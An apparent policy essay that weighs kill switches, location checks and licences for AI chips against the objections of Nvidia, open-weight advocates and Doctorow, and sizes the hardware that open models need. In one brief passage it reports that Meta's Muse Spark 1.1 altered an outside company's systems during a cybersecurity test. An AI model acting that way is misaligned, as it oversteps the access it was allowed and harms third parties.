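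The CAIS Action Fund quotes a clause that bars reading the Act as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip stop or slow down outside a permitted area. Like Nvidia, which publicly opposes kill switches, the group believes backdoors and remote shutdown would make chips vulnerable. It says a chip with ping-based verification would keep working normally even if moved to another country. The software would not have access to what the chip was computing, and the location data would go to companies, which would notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

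The CAIS Action Fund says the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the clause it quotes only stops officials from using the Act to demand one. It would still allow a chipmaker to install a kill switch voluntarily, or Congress to require one in another law.

IAPS is less opposed to disabling chips. It considers location checks useful on their own, but says regulators could later add "region locking". This would disable a chip whose location nobody could verify, or limit some of its capabilities until the owner explained. Printer makers already do something similar with ink cartridges. A failed location check could therefore trigger a kill switch, and the clause seems to address this possibility by mentioning geofencing.

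In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0. It let the Commerce Department choose among several kinds of check, including pings and audits, and gave it more time. Rehman, who thinks the delays are far too long, compares the two versions:

| Requirement | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Security mechanisms on exported chips | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
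| Rule on reporting possible diversion or tampering | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Assessment of enhanced mechanisms | 1 year after enactment | 2 years after enactment |
| Enhanced mechanisms, if found appropriate | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them, within 2 years of the assessment |

Commerce could act sooner than these limits require. If the bill became law in December 2026 with the March deadlines, basic checks would be due by December 2027, and enhanced ones might not arrive until the end of 2030. A House amendment dated 28 June 2026 loosened the reporting rule further (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The committee's version had required the rule to include a duty to tell BIS when a check failed to rule out diversion, whereas under the amendment the rule "may include" one.

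In July, lawmakers moved to add the bill and two other export-control measures to the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the House bill, said in November that Nvidia had privately told him the tracking was feasible, according to *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (Newsroom America, 2026).

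On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the three measures (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Faisal describes the Chip Security Act as directing the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring. The inventory option could be a weakness, because CSET found that inventory software wasn't secure enough.

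The House text of the defence bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. Neither Political Wire nor Faisal mentions the clause on kill switches, so it is unclear from their accounts of the deal whether the clause survived the negotiations. If it did, Commerce can't use the Act to require a switch, even as one of the enhanced mechanisms. Removing the clause wouldn't by itself create a duty to install a switch, but the committee's definition of a security mechanism included software, firmware and hardware measures, and a future Secretary could try to stretch it to cover one.

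### What tracking adds to a shutdown

Suppose investigators trace an attack by an open-weight model to a cloud company with data centres in several countries. Location records could help them work out which site holds the chips and which government has authority there. Officials could then send an order or an inspector. The chips would keep running until someone at the site complied or the authorities forced their way in.

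Pings alone wouldn't give inspectors a chip's address. A 32 km radius covers about 3,200 square kilometres, more than four times the area of Singapore, and CSET found that the method can't reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart. The authorities would also need a register linking each chip to an owner and an address. IAPS recommends combining location checks with a central register. The March 2026 version of the Act would allow but not require Commerce to set up such a register for advanced chips sold abroad, listing where each one is and who uses it. Rehman wants the register to be compulsory.

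Knowing a chip's exact location reveals little about what it is doing. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be running cloud services for an American company or could be part of a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. Remote rental adds to the problem because the person using the chip may be in another country. A location check also can't distinguish a chip running an open-weight model to translate documents from one running the same model to attack a bank.

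Tracking also works best on the owners who are least likely to cause trouble, because someone who wants to hide a chip can disconnect it. A disconnected chip keeps working under location verification, whereas under offline licensing it would eventually run out of permitted time and stop. BIS gets at most a report that the chip has stopped responding, with its last known location. The agency then has to find the chip, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained.

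The Act covers chips exported to foreign countries or transferred within them, so it wouldn't apply to a data centre in Virginia. Abroad, the system that the CAIS Action Fund describes would alert the government to diversion or tampering, but not to a dangerous model running on a chip that was where its licence allowed.

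## The case against any kill switch: chipmakers, security engineers and foreign buyers

Nvidia, whose chips would be the main ones to carry a kill switch, rejects the idea. Its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., gave the company's reasons in an August 2025 blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The post was partly a denial, because a Chinese regulator had alleged a week earlier that outsiders could track Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely. But Reber also argued that nobody should add such a switch, even with good intentions.

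### Nvidia's argument

Reber worries mainly about attackers. If the authorities can stop a chip, a criminal or a hostile government can try to do the same, so he calls built-in switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Security engineers prefer "defense in depth", which means layering safeguards so that one failure can't bring down the whole system. A kill switch works against this principle because, if one authority can shut down millions of chips, an intruder who takes over that authority could stop them all.

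He also lists uses of Nvidia's processors, including CT and MRI scanners, air-traffic radar, city traffic systems and self-driving cars. A chip that stopped in one of these at the wrong moment could kill someone. However, the proposals cover much less than his list. CNAS and Petrie designed their licensing schemes for data-centre accelerators, and even the Chip Security Act, which requires only location checks, leaves out consumer hardware and small devices at the edge of a network, according to CSIS. The chip inside a scanner would probably not need a licence, but a hospital that has its scans analysed in the cloud could still lose that service if the cloud company's chips stopped.

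Reber's other objection is about consent. He calls a hardwired switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control" and compares it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. Some supporters of kill switches had pointed out that people can already locate or wipe a lost phone remotely. Reber replies that those are optional software features that the phone's owner controls.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool fitted this description when the company announced it in December 2025 as opt-in software that customers would install themselves. It could read data from the chips but couldn't change how they worked, and Nvidia planned to publish the code of the part that runs on customers' machines. Nvidia recently decided to require the tool of neoclouds outside the United States, so it will no longer be optional for them, though it still can't stop a chip. Petrie's firmware licence also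 falls between Reber's two categories. It wouldn't be permanent, since the manufacturer could remove it with an update, but the owner couldn't remove it.

Supporters of licensing say they aren't asking for a secret backdoor. CNAS and Petrie have published their designs, buyers would know about the licence before they paid, and outside experts could look for mistakes. This answers Reber's complaint about controls that work without the user's knowledge, but not his complaint about consent, because a switch that the owner could turn off would be useless against an owner who was misusing a model. Openness also doesn't remove the single point of failure, since the chips would still stop if the licensing service stayed down for longer than their licences lasted.

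Nvidia's firmware signing key is already a single point of failure. The H100 runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed, so someone who stole the key could sign firmware that disables the chip. But the thief would still have to get it onto each machine, and the owner could refuse the update. Under a licensing scheme, a chip stops working if it doesn't receive a new license, so the owner can't protect it by refusing new files.

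### The H20 episode

The H20 is a data-centre chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, with less computing power than the H100. In April 2025, the US government began requiring an export licence for it, and Nvidia expected charges of up to $5.5 billion as a result, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia says its AI chips have no 'kill switches and backdoors'*. In July, the government promised to lift the restriction, and Nvidia said it would resume sales.

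Meanwhile, members of Congress were proposing to track exported chips. Representative Bill Foster, who designed computer chips when he worked as a physicist, told Reuters that much of the necessary technology was already in Nvidia's products, and independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. Foster also wanted to stop chips from starting up unless they were properly licensed under export controls. In late July, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring location checks.

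Beijing's response came in several steps:

- On 21 July, the Ministry of State Security warned on its WeChat account that foreign chips and software might contain backdoors. It suggested domestic products for the most sensitive positions.
- On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned Nvidia to explain the "backdoor" risks of the H20. The notice, which Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates, cited unnamed American AI experts as having revealed that Nvidia's tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies were mature. It gave no technical evidence. Nvidia denied the allegation the same evening, and Reber's post followed in August.
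- By 12 August, officials had sent notices to a range of companies discouraging them from using the H20. The guidance was strongest for government and national-security work, but it was not an outright ban, according to a Bloomberg report that Advisor Perspectives (2025) carried.
- Also in August, data-centre operators received instructions to buy at least half of their chips from Chinese manufacturers, as PC Gamer's *Raising a digital digit to Nvidia* recounts.
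- By early November, the government had told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove their foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025).

The summons itself was mild. Geopolitechs says that Chinese law doesn't normally treat a summons as a penalty, and that the likely fines on the company were at most 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. The greater threat was a formal cybersecurity review. The American memory-chip maker Micron failed one in May 2023, and some Chinese operators of critical infrastructure had to remove its products.

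### Whether the suspicion drove buyers away

CSIS treats the H20 as an early example of the backlash that security features in chips can cause. The timing supports this, since reports emerged within two weeks of the summons that Beijing was steering companies away from the chip. Asia Times reports that officials were worried about tracking and remote shutdown, though they had not shown that the H20 had either feature.

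But Beijing also had commercial reasons to discourage purchases, and might well have restricted the H20 even if nobody in Washington had mentioned a kill switch. Asia Times cites a Financial Times report that officials were asking technology companies why they needed H20s instead of Chinese chips. The November order applied to all foreign AI chips, including those from AMD and Intel, although Beijing had accused only Nvidia in its July notice. And Micron failed its review two years before the Chip Security Act existed.

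Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy Albright Stonebridge Group, thought Beijing was using the investigation to warn American legislators against requiring tracking hardware. He told EE Times that the chips were vital to China's progress in AI (excerpted in Climateer Investing, 2025). On this view, Beijing complained because it wanted to keep buying American chips without trackers.

Chinese companies don't seem to have been very frightened either, since the government had to tell them to stop buying. Smugglers also kept finding customers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Those customers might feel differently about a switch that Washington had announced and could use.

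The H20 episode is therefore good evidence that a government already trying to replace American chips will exploit suspicions of a kill switch, but much weaker evidence about private buyers or countries on good terms with the United States. For those countries, CSIS uses the F-35, an American fighter jet, as a comparison. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered or backed away from purchases, partly because they worried about American control through the aircraft's software. Rising costs and a wish for independence also played a part, so it is hard to tell how much the software mattered.

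Some companies expect tracking to increase sales. Six of them wrote to congressional leaders supporting the Chip Security Act, saying it would speed up export approvals and open new markets, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify chips' locations, but warns that a government mandate would look like growing American control over AI technology.

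A kill switch would require more trust than tracking does. A foreign buyer would have to believe that Washington would keep renewing the licences during a trade dispute. Publishing the design would do little to reassure the buyer, because it would confirm that the United States had the power the buyer was worried about. If buyers moved to another supplier, such as a Chinese manufacturer, Nvidia would lose sales. The new chips would also be outside the scheme, so the switch couldn't stop an open-weight model running on them.

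### The Clipper chip

Reber cites the Clipper chip, a US government project of the 1990s, as proof that built-in access for the authorities goes wrong. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) gives a first-hand account of the project. In 1992, AT&T announced a device that encrypted phone calls. The government worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, so the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed an alternative and persuaded AT&T to switch to it.

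The Clipper chip encrypted calls but left the police a way to read them. This arrangement was called key escrow:

1. Each chip had its own secret key. Two government agencies each held one share of a copy, and neither share was enough on its own.
2. At the start of a call, the chip sent a short block of data along with the encrypted speech. The block contained the chip's serial number and the key for that call, which the chip had encrypted with its own secret key.
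3. Police who had intercepted the call could read the serial number with a key common to the whole system. They would then ask the two agencies for their shares, combine them to recover the chip's secret key, and use it to unlock the key for the call.

Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, wondered what stopped people from using the encryption without sending a genuine block. He found that the receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it got a block with a valid 16-bit checksum, a short number calculated from the rest of the data. Such a checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a user could keep trying made-up blocks until one passed. The call would still be encrypted, but the police would find nothing useful in the block.

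Reber writes that researchers found flaws that could let "malicious parties" tamper with the system. That is slightly misleading, because the flaw Blaze discovered let users escape the government's access and didn't help outsiders listen to calls. For kill switches, his discovery is more a warning about owners than about hackers, since owners may find an easy way around a control that looks secure in theory.

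NIST (1994), the federal standards agency, replied to Blaze's findings by stressing that Clipper technology was available to the private sector on a "strictly voluntary basis". But companies could export Clipper products freely, while they needed a special licence to export other products with strong encryption. Aarne, Fist and Withers suggest a similar bargain for AI chips, but it didn't work for Clipper. AT&T was the only company that ever made a full product with the chip, even though the government had agreed to buy a large number. By the end of the 1990s, the government had given up and relaxed the export rules.

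Blaze thinks key escrow would probably have failed even if the Clipper chip had worked perfectly. The growing database of users' keys would have been a very attractive target. Clipper also required special hardware when software could encrypt messages for almost nothing, and AT&T's device cost more than $1,000.

### How a licence differs from an escrowed key

Reber's warning about hackers applies more to remote "off" commands than to expiring licences. A stolen command key could stop every connected chip within seconds. A thief who stole the key for signing licences could issue them to chips that the regulator wanted to stop, which would weaken the scheme but wouldn't interrupt anybody's work. The thief also couldn't use that key to read anything, whereas Clipper's escrowed keys would have let a thief listen to private calls unnoticed. To stop licensed chips, an attacker would have to block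 renewals, perhaps by taking the authority's servers offline, and licences that last for several days would give engineers time to repair the servers.

Licensing also requires fewer secrets than Clipper did. Clipper's agencies had to store key material for every device, while a licensing authority could sign all its licences with one private key and keep an ordinary list of chips. However, the loss of that key would affect the whole scheme.

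Another difference is that Clipper had to compete with nearly free software, while no software can replace a data-centre accelerator. A company that trains frontier models would probably accept a licence rather than give up the best chips. Someone who only wants to run a downloaded model might not need chips that good. Critics asked in 1993 why criminals would use encryption that the government had announced it could read. It is just as hard to see why a criminal would run a dangerous model on a licensed chip if an unlicensed one would work.

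The police also managed better without Clipper than they had feared. Blaze found that in 2010, investigators encountered encryption in only six of 3,194 legal wiretaps, and it never stopped them from getting evidence. They could often find an unencrypted copy on somebody's computer. An opponent of kill switches could argue that the authorities would adapt to open-weight models in the same way, by finding the person responsible or seizing the machine. This would help less if the harm came before they could investigate.

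### The chip industry's doubts about tracking

Chipmakers have opposed the Chip Security Act, even though it does not require a kill switch. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (March 2026), John Neuffer, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, objected to "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". He also called the mechanisms costly and warned that rushing to require them could damage global trust in American chips. The association's members include Nvidia.

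Cost is the weakest of these objections. CSIS, which is sceptical of the Act, estimates that a company like Nvidia would spend less than $1 million on a firmware update and $2.5–12.5 million a year on a network of 100 to 500 servers. Designing a single leading AI chip costs more than $500 million. Audits, legal work and compliance staff would add to the cost of tracking, but probably not enough to make it unaffordable.

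Foster has cast doubt on the claim that tracking might be infeasible. In an interview that MIT Technology Review published on 12 November 2026, he said that when technical safeguards came up in private discussions, Nvidia's representatives had said "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) summarises the interview. Foster cosponsors the Act, and he said that Nvidia never put anything in writing. The company didn't respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

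Nvidia's behaviour since then makes the account easier to believe. In October, when the magazine asked whether Fleet Intelligence could help prevent smuggling, Nvidia avoided the question and called the known diversion of chips "a drop in the bucket" compared with China's domestic computing power. By 3 December, Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, was telling senators that the company had deployed the tool "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling". It is now hard to argue that tracking is impossible, at least for the newer chips that the tool supports.

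Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced AI chip, with a check that the licence is valid before the chip could connect. Nvidia's reported answer was about tracking, not licensing, but Neuffer's word "untested" would still apply to this bill.

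## The case from defenders of open models and general-purpose computing

Nvidia also opposes restrictions on open-weight models themselves. In July 2026, it joined Microsoft, Google, Meta and many other companies in signing Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter to American policymakers. The letter argues that people should be able to run AI without depending on one supplier. It doesn't discuss switches in chips, but a chip that needs a renewed licence would make people depend on whoever issues the licences.

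### The July 2026 letter

The signatories were reacting to Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot that nearly matched the best American models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes its release as a shock to Silicon Valley. Reports followed that some US officials wanted to stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. The letter is dated 24 July and had 77 signatories within three days, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* (2026). Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports 235 signatories by 2 August, including OpenAI, which signed late. The list includes AMD and Intel, which make AI chips, but not Anthropic.

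The signatories argue that open weights let many organisations build on the same model, which forces developers to compete with each other, as well as the companies that sell cloud services, chips and applications. A hospital or a small manufacturer can run a cheap, specialised model for routine work and pay for a frontier model only when it needs one.

They also want customers to have more control. With their own copy of the weights, companies can keep their data in-house, adapt the model and run it wherever they like, and they won't lose what they have built in a dispute with a supplier. Customers of a closed model depend on the provider to keep offering it, as Anthropic's customers had seen a month earlier, when US export rules led the company to withdraw two of its models. Willison thinks that episode made it reasonable to worry about government limits on open models too.

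On safety, the signatories say that relying on a few closed models creates "a small number of single points of failure". They also argue that more people can examine an open model and find its weaknesses, and that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. They concede that developers can't control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they don't say how anyone should stop a dangerous copy.

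### What a licensed chip would take away

Suppose a company downloads a model so that nobody can cut off its access, and runs it on chips with Petrie's firmware licence. The model's developer can't stop the company from using the model, but the regulator can in about a week, by refusing to renew the licences.

In one respect, the company would be worse off than a customer of a closed model. Anthropic's customers can switch to Google's model if Anthropic withdraws one, but if a regulator refuses the company a licence, it can't run any model or other software on those chips. It also has no other regulator to apply to, so the competition that the signatories value wouldn't protect it.

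But the company would keep most of the benefits of open weights. Firmware that only counts clock cycles doesn't read the company's data, change the model or charge for each answer. The company would still have the weights, and could run them on an unlicensed chip if it had one.

The terms of the licence would determine how much independence a company lost. If the regulator renewed licences automatically except in a declared emergency, most companies would rarely notice the scheme. But Petrie's proposal would also let regulators ask what the chips are for. If they began approving some uses and refusing others, the company would need a government's permission to run its model, even though it had downloaded the model to avoid needing permission.

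### Doctorow's argument about general-purpose computers

Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital-rights campaigner, warned about computers that disobey their owners long before anyone could download a large language model. His talk to a hacker conference in Berlin, *The Coming War on General Computation* (Doctorow, 2011), began with the failure of copy protection for software, music and films.

Doctorow thinks computers are like wheels, since a machine that can run other programs can run a forbidden one too. Nobody would try to stop bank robberies by redesigning the wheel, because nobody knows how to make a wheel that works for everyone except robbers. Legislators tend to think of a program as a feature of a computer, like a hands-free phone in a car. A law can ban those phones because a car without one is still a car.

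The nearest substitute is a computer that could run the forbidden program but has software to block it. The owner would delete that software if they could, so the designer has to hide it or put it beyond the owner's reach. Doctorow calls this spyware. Further restrictions follow, as they did with copy protection. Publishers who locked their files had to stop users from finding the keys, and then from telling each other how to find them. An international treaty in 1996 led to laws against both, but copying still became easier.

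Security chips don't have to work against their owners. Doctorow's sequel, *The coming civil war over general purpose computing* (2012), describes two ways to use the same chip. In "lockdown" mode, the chip starts only software signed by parties that someone else has chosen. In "certainty" mode, which Doctorow favours, the owner chooses whom to trust, and the chip reports truthfully what software it finds. The H100 is already locked down, because it runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed. A licensing scheme would give a regulator a say over a chip that its owner already doesn't fully control.

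Part of Doctorow's argument doesn't apply to Petrie's firmware. The firmware would stop all work when the licence runs out, so it doesn't need spyware to tell forbidden programs from permitted ones. But it would still have to resist tampering by the hardware's owner, and someone else would decide whether to renew the licence. Richard Stallman, who founded the free-software movement, made a similar complaint about what he called "treacherous computing". In the GNU Project's *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, he warned that every operation might come to need explicit permission.

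Two of Doctorow's examples involve switches that stop everything:

- In 2006, a robotic parking garage in Hoboken, New Jersey, with room for 314 cars, locked in all the cars it held during a dispute over a software licence. The garage's owners paid, although they maintained that they didn't owe the money.
- After Russian looters took tractors from Ukraine to Chechnya, a dealership tracked the machines and disabled them remotely. Many people cheered, but Doctorow wrote on his blog, Pluralistic, that anyone who could "pressure, hack, or convince" the manufacturer, John Deere, could do the same to any of its tractors. In *The mad king's digital killswitch* (Pluralistic, 2025), he added that the US president could order it.

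The garage shows how much bargaining power a licensor gains when a machine can't run without its licence. The tractors are a less exact comparison, because the dealer sent a command, while a chip licence runs out on its own. But a government that controlled the licensing authority could stop every licensed chip within days by withholding renewals.

A regulator could let harmless work continue by having the chip identify which model it was running, but the chip would then have to inspect its owner's programs, and Doctorow's complaint about spyware would apply. Without that inspection, a licence could only block everything the chip runs, including the harmless work.

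Doctorow's essay *The battle for Ring Zero* (2022) raises a further problem with security hardware that owners can't inspect or change. If the manufacturer can't change it either, nobody can repair a flaw in it. This is a stronger objection to Petrie's 2025 design, which builds the licence check into the chip's circuits, than to his firmware version, which Nvidia could update.

### Right-to-compute laws

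Some American states have considered laws to protect computer owners from government restrictions. Montana passed the first, the *Right to Compute Act*, which the governor signed on 16 April 2025. It treats owning and using "computational resources" as part of the rights to property and free expression in the state constitution. The definition covers hardware, software and machine learning, and does not distinguish between a laptop and a data centre.

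Any state or local restriction on lawful private use must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The interest must be "of the highest order", and the government must have no less restrictive way to achieve it. The Act gives four examples of such interests:

- requiring risk policies for critical infrastructure that AI controls
- dealing with fraud
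- protecting people from those who knowingly spread deepfakes
- preventing nuisances from data-centre buildings

A Montana chip-licensing scheme might struggle to pass this test. A court would probably accept that preventing a biological attack is a compelling interest, but a licence that stopped all of an owner's work would be hard to defend as narrowly tailored. The state could also often use less restrictive means, such as an order against the person misusing the model. The Act wouldn't shield that person because it protects only lawful uses.

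Montana's Act would do little against a federal kill switch, because it covers only state and local government and expressly does not override federal law. It also places no limits on chipmakers, so Nvidia could install a switch in chips sold in Montana without violating the Act.

Senator Daniel Zolnikov's first draft of Montana's right-to-compute bill combined that right with a duty to keep an off switch. Anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure would have had to be able to disable that control and return the facility to human operators "within a reasonable amount of time", and to test a backup plan every year. The final Act requires only a reasonable risk-management policy, which the operator can write after the system is running. Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) still lists the Act under a title that mentions shutdowns. Even the original duty wouldn't have required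 a kill switch in a chip, because an operator could have met it by disconnecting the AI from a power station's controls and leaving the computer on.

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that writes model bills for states, has promoted one nearly identical to Montana's law, according to the R Street Institute's *‘Right-to-Compute’ Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year*. But in April 2026, Montana was still the only state with such a law. In *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute*, ALEC Action urged New Hampshire to become the second. The New Hampshire bill instead went to "interim study" and did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)*.

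An Ohio House committee approved an amended right-to-compute bill on 10 June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*, but the full House had not passed it by August. South Dakota has considered a similar measure, according to Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket*. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Some States Are Resisting Unnecessary AI Regulations* (2025), which supports these measures, says Idaho's proposal dealt only with regulation of AI and did not create a broader right to compute.

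### Who would accept a switch on industrial chips

Some opponents of a kill switch want to protect open models, some want to protect personal computers, and others want to keep users independent of a central authority. Limiting the switch to data-centre chips would satisfy some of them.

The letter's signatories object to restricting the models. Their argument would conflict with a licence that the government used to enforce a ban on a model, whatever chips the licence covered, but not with one used only against smugglers.

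Doctorow worries mainly about machines that people own and rely on, including phones, cars and hearing aids. A scheme for data-centre chips would not affect these at first. But capable models also run on personal machines, so a government that wanted to stop every copy would be tempted to extend the scheme to them. Doctorow foresaw this kind of extension in 2012, when he asked how far the norm of making devices that users can't override would spread.

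Doctorow did consider an exception for aircraft and nuclear power stations. Those industries already accept inspections without notice, so he thought official control of their software might not spread to the rest of life. A supporter of licensing could make the same argument about large data centres, which are few and industrial, but they don't face comparable inspections. Doctorow is unlikely to agree, since in *The battle for Ring Zero* he calls himself "a lot more dogmatic" than allies who accept locked-down computers for some purposes.

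Other defenders of openness would accept controls on industrial hardware. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that hardware governance is preferable to restrictions on open models. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum who favours decentralised technology, has proposed a way to pause industrial AI hardware while leaving personal computers running. Nvidia, however, rejects kill switches even in data centres.

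Limiting the switch to large data centres would not answer the objection to a central authority. Small companies, universities and hospitals often rent computing power from these data centres, so a refused licence could stop their work too. The signatories' complaint about single points of failure in closed AI applies equally to an office that licenses everyone's chips.

### Amodei's reply

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the letter on 27 July in a post on the company's website. Some people had accused the company of wanting to ban open-weight models to protect its own closed ones. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses.

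He disagreed about safety, arguing that open models may be riskier than closed ones because it is very difficult to monitor their use or apply safeguards to them, and "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". He also doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, a capable enough model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence could take years. The signatories had written mainly about cybersecurity, where defenders can use a model to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Their argument is much weaker for biology, because people can't be protected from a new virus as quickly as software can be patched.

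But Amodei thought that banning American businesses from using open models would do nothing about misuse, because the people to worry about are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. He called instead for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. To be effective, the tests would have to apply globally, including in China. He also wanted tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one.

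None of these measures would stop a copy that was already running. If a model passed its tests and later proved dangerous, its developer still couldn't recall it. A kill switch might help in that situation, but Amodei's chip proposals are meant to keep chips out of China, not to turn them off.

Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Nvidia sells chips to people who run open ones. That is a reason to check their claims, though it doesn't make either side wrong.

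### MacCarthy's case for government review

The US government runs a voluntary safety review for advanced AI models, but apparently leaves out open-weight ones. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, calls this a mistake in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (Tech Policy Press, 2026). He agrees with the letter's signatories that banning open models as a class would be "a terrible idea", but thinks publishing a model's weights shouldn't excuse a company from safety checks. His example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that altered an outside company's systems during a cybersecurity test. Meta planned to release the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason to test that model less rigorously.

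A common objection is that reviewing an open model is pointless, because users can strip out its safeguards in minutes. MacCarthy replies that people can remove safeguards from closed models too, and that this is no reason to leave them out. This answers the objection only in part, because reviewers who tested an open model with its safeguards in place would learn little about how it behaved without them. They would have to test a stripped version as well.

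MacCarthy would ban models that failed the review. Critics say such a ban couldn't work, because copies spread around the world within minutes. He answers that most people would still need a platform such as Hugging Face to download the model, or a cloud company such as Amazon to run it, and both are subject to US law. Some people would break the ban, as they break bans on guns and child sexual abuse material, but the model would become far less attractive to ordinary users and companies. He would rely on cooperation with other countries, especially China, to enforce the ban at data centres abroad.

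Banning a model's distribution and ordering cloud companies to stop running it would be much quicker than a hardware kill switch, since neither needs new chips. An order to a cloud company could also target one model without affecting the company's other customers, provided the company could tell who was running it. But a ban on distribution wouldn't delete copies people had already downloaded or stop them from sharing those copies privately. Anyone with a copy and a suitable machine could still run the model without Hugging Face or Amazon.

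## Which machines run open-weight models, and which a switch would reach

The best open-weight models of late 2026 need about 20 data-centre accelerators, while much smaller ones run on a single gaming card, which no licensing scheme would cover. None of these machines has a kill switch today. If a law required one in new accelerators, existing chips would still run without it for years.

### How many chips a model needs

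At the start of December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot put the weights on Hugging Face in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the model's lag behind closed models from the date one first reached the same score on an index of AI abilities. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind by 3 December.

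To run at a useful speed, a model's weights generally have to fit in the memory of the chips that run it:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

A model with a trillion parameters stored at 4 bits each takes up 500 GB. Holding it in memory requires seven accelerators with 80 GB each, such as the H100, or 21 gaming cards with 24 GB each.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as "3T-class", or about three trillion parameters. The model card for its predecessor, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion, which would take up 1.4 TB at 4 bits each. The actual files take up about 1.56 TB, according to Featherless, a company that hosts open models. They are larger because the format also stores scaling factors and some parts of the model probably use more bits. K3.1 Pro is in the same size class, so it should need roughly the same hardware.

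People can shrink the model further. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* stores most of K3's weights at about 2.5 bits each and fits on one server with eight H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory. Compression this heavy usually makes a model somewhat less accurate.

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in April 2026, is a good example of a small model. Its 35 billion parameters take up 17.5 GB at 4 bits each. GMI Cloud, which rents out chips, describes a tier of open models that run on one gaming card or one data-centre chip.

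The table shows the smallest number of chips or machines that could hold each model's weights. The middle column assumes 2.5 bits for every weight, so the real compressed models need slightly more memory.

| Hardware | Kimi K3, as released (1.56 TB) | Kimi K3 at 2.5 bits (875 GB) | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B at 4 bits (17.5 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 accelerator, 141 GB | 12 | 7 | 1 |
| H100 accelerator, 80 GB | 20 | 11 | 1 |
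| DGX Spark desktop computer, 128 GB | 13 | 7 | 1 |
| RTX 5090 gaming card, 32 GB | 49 | 28 | 1 |
| RTX 4090 gaming card, 24 GB | 65 | 37 | 1 |

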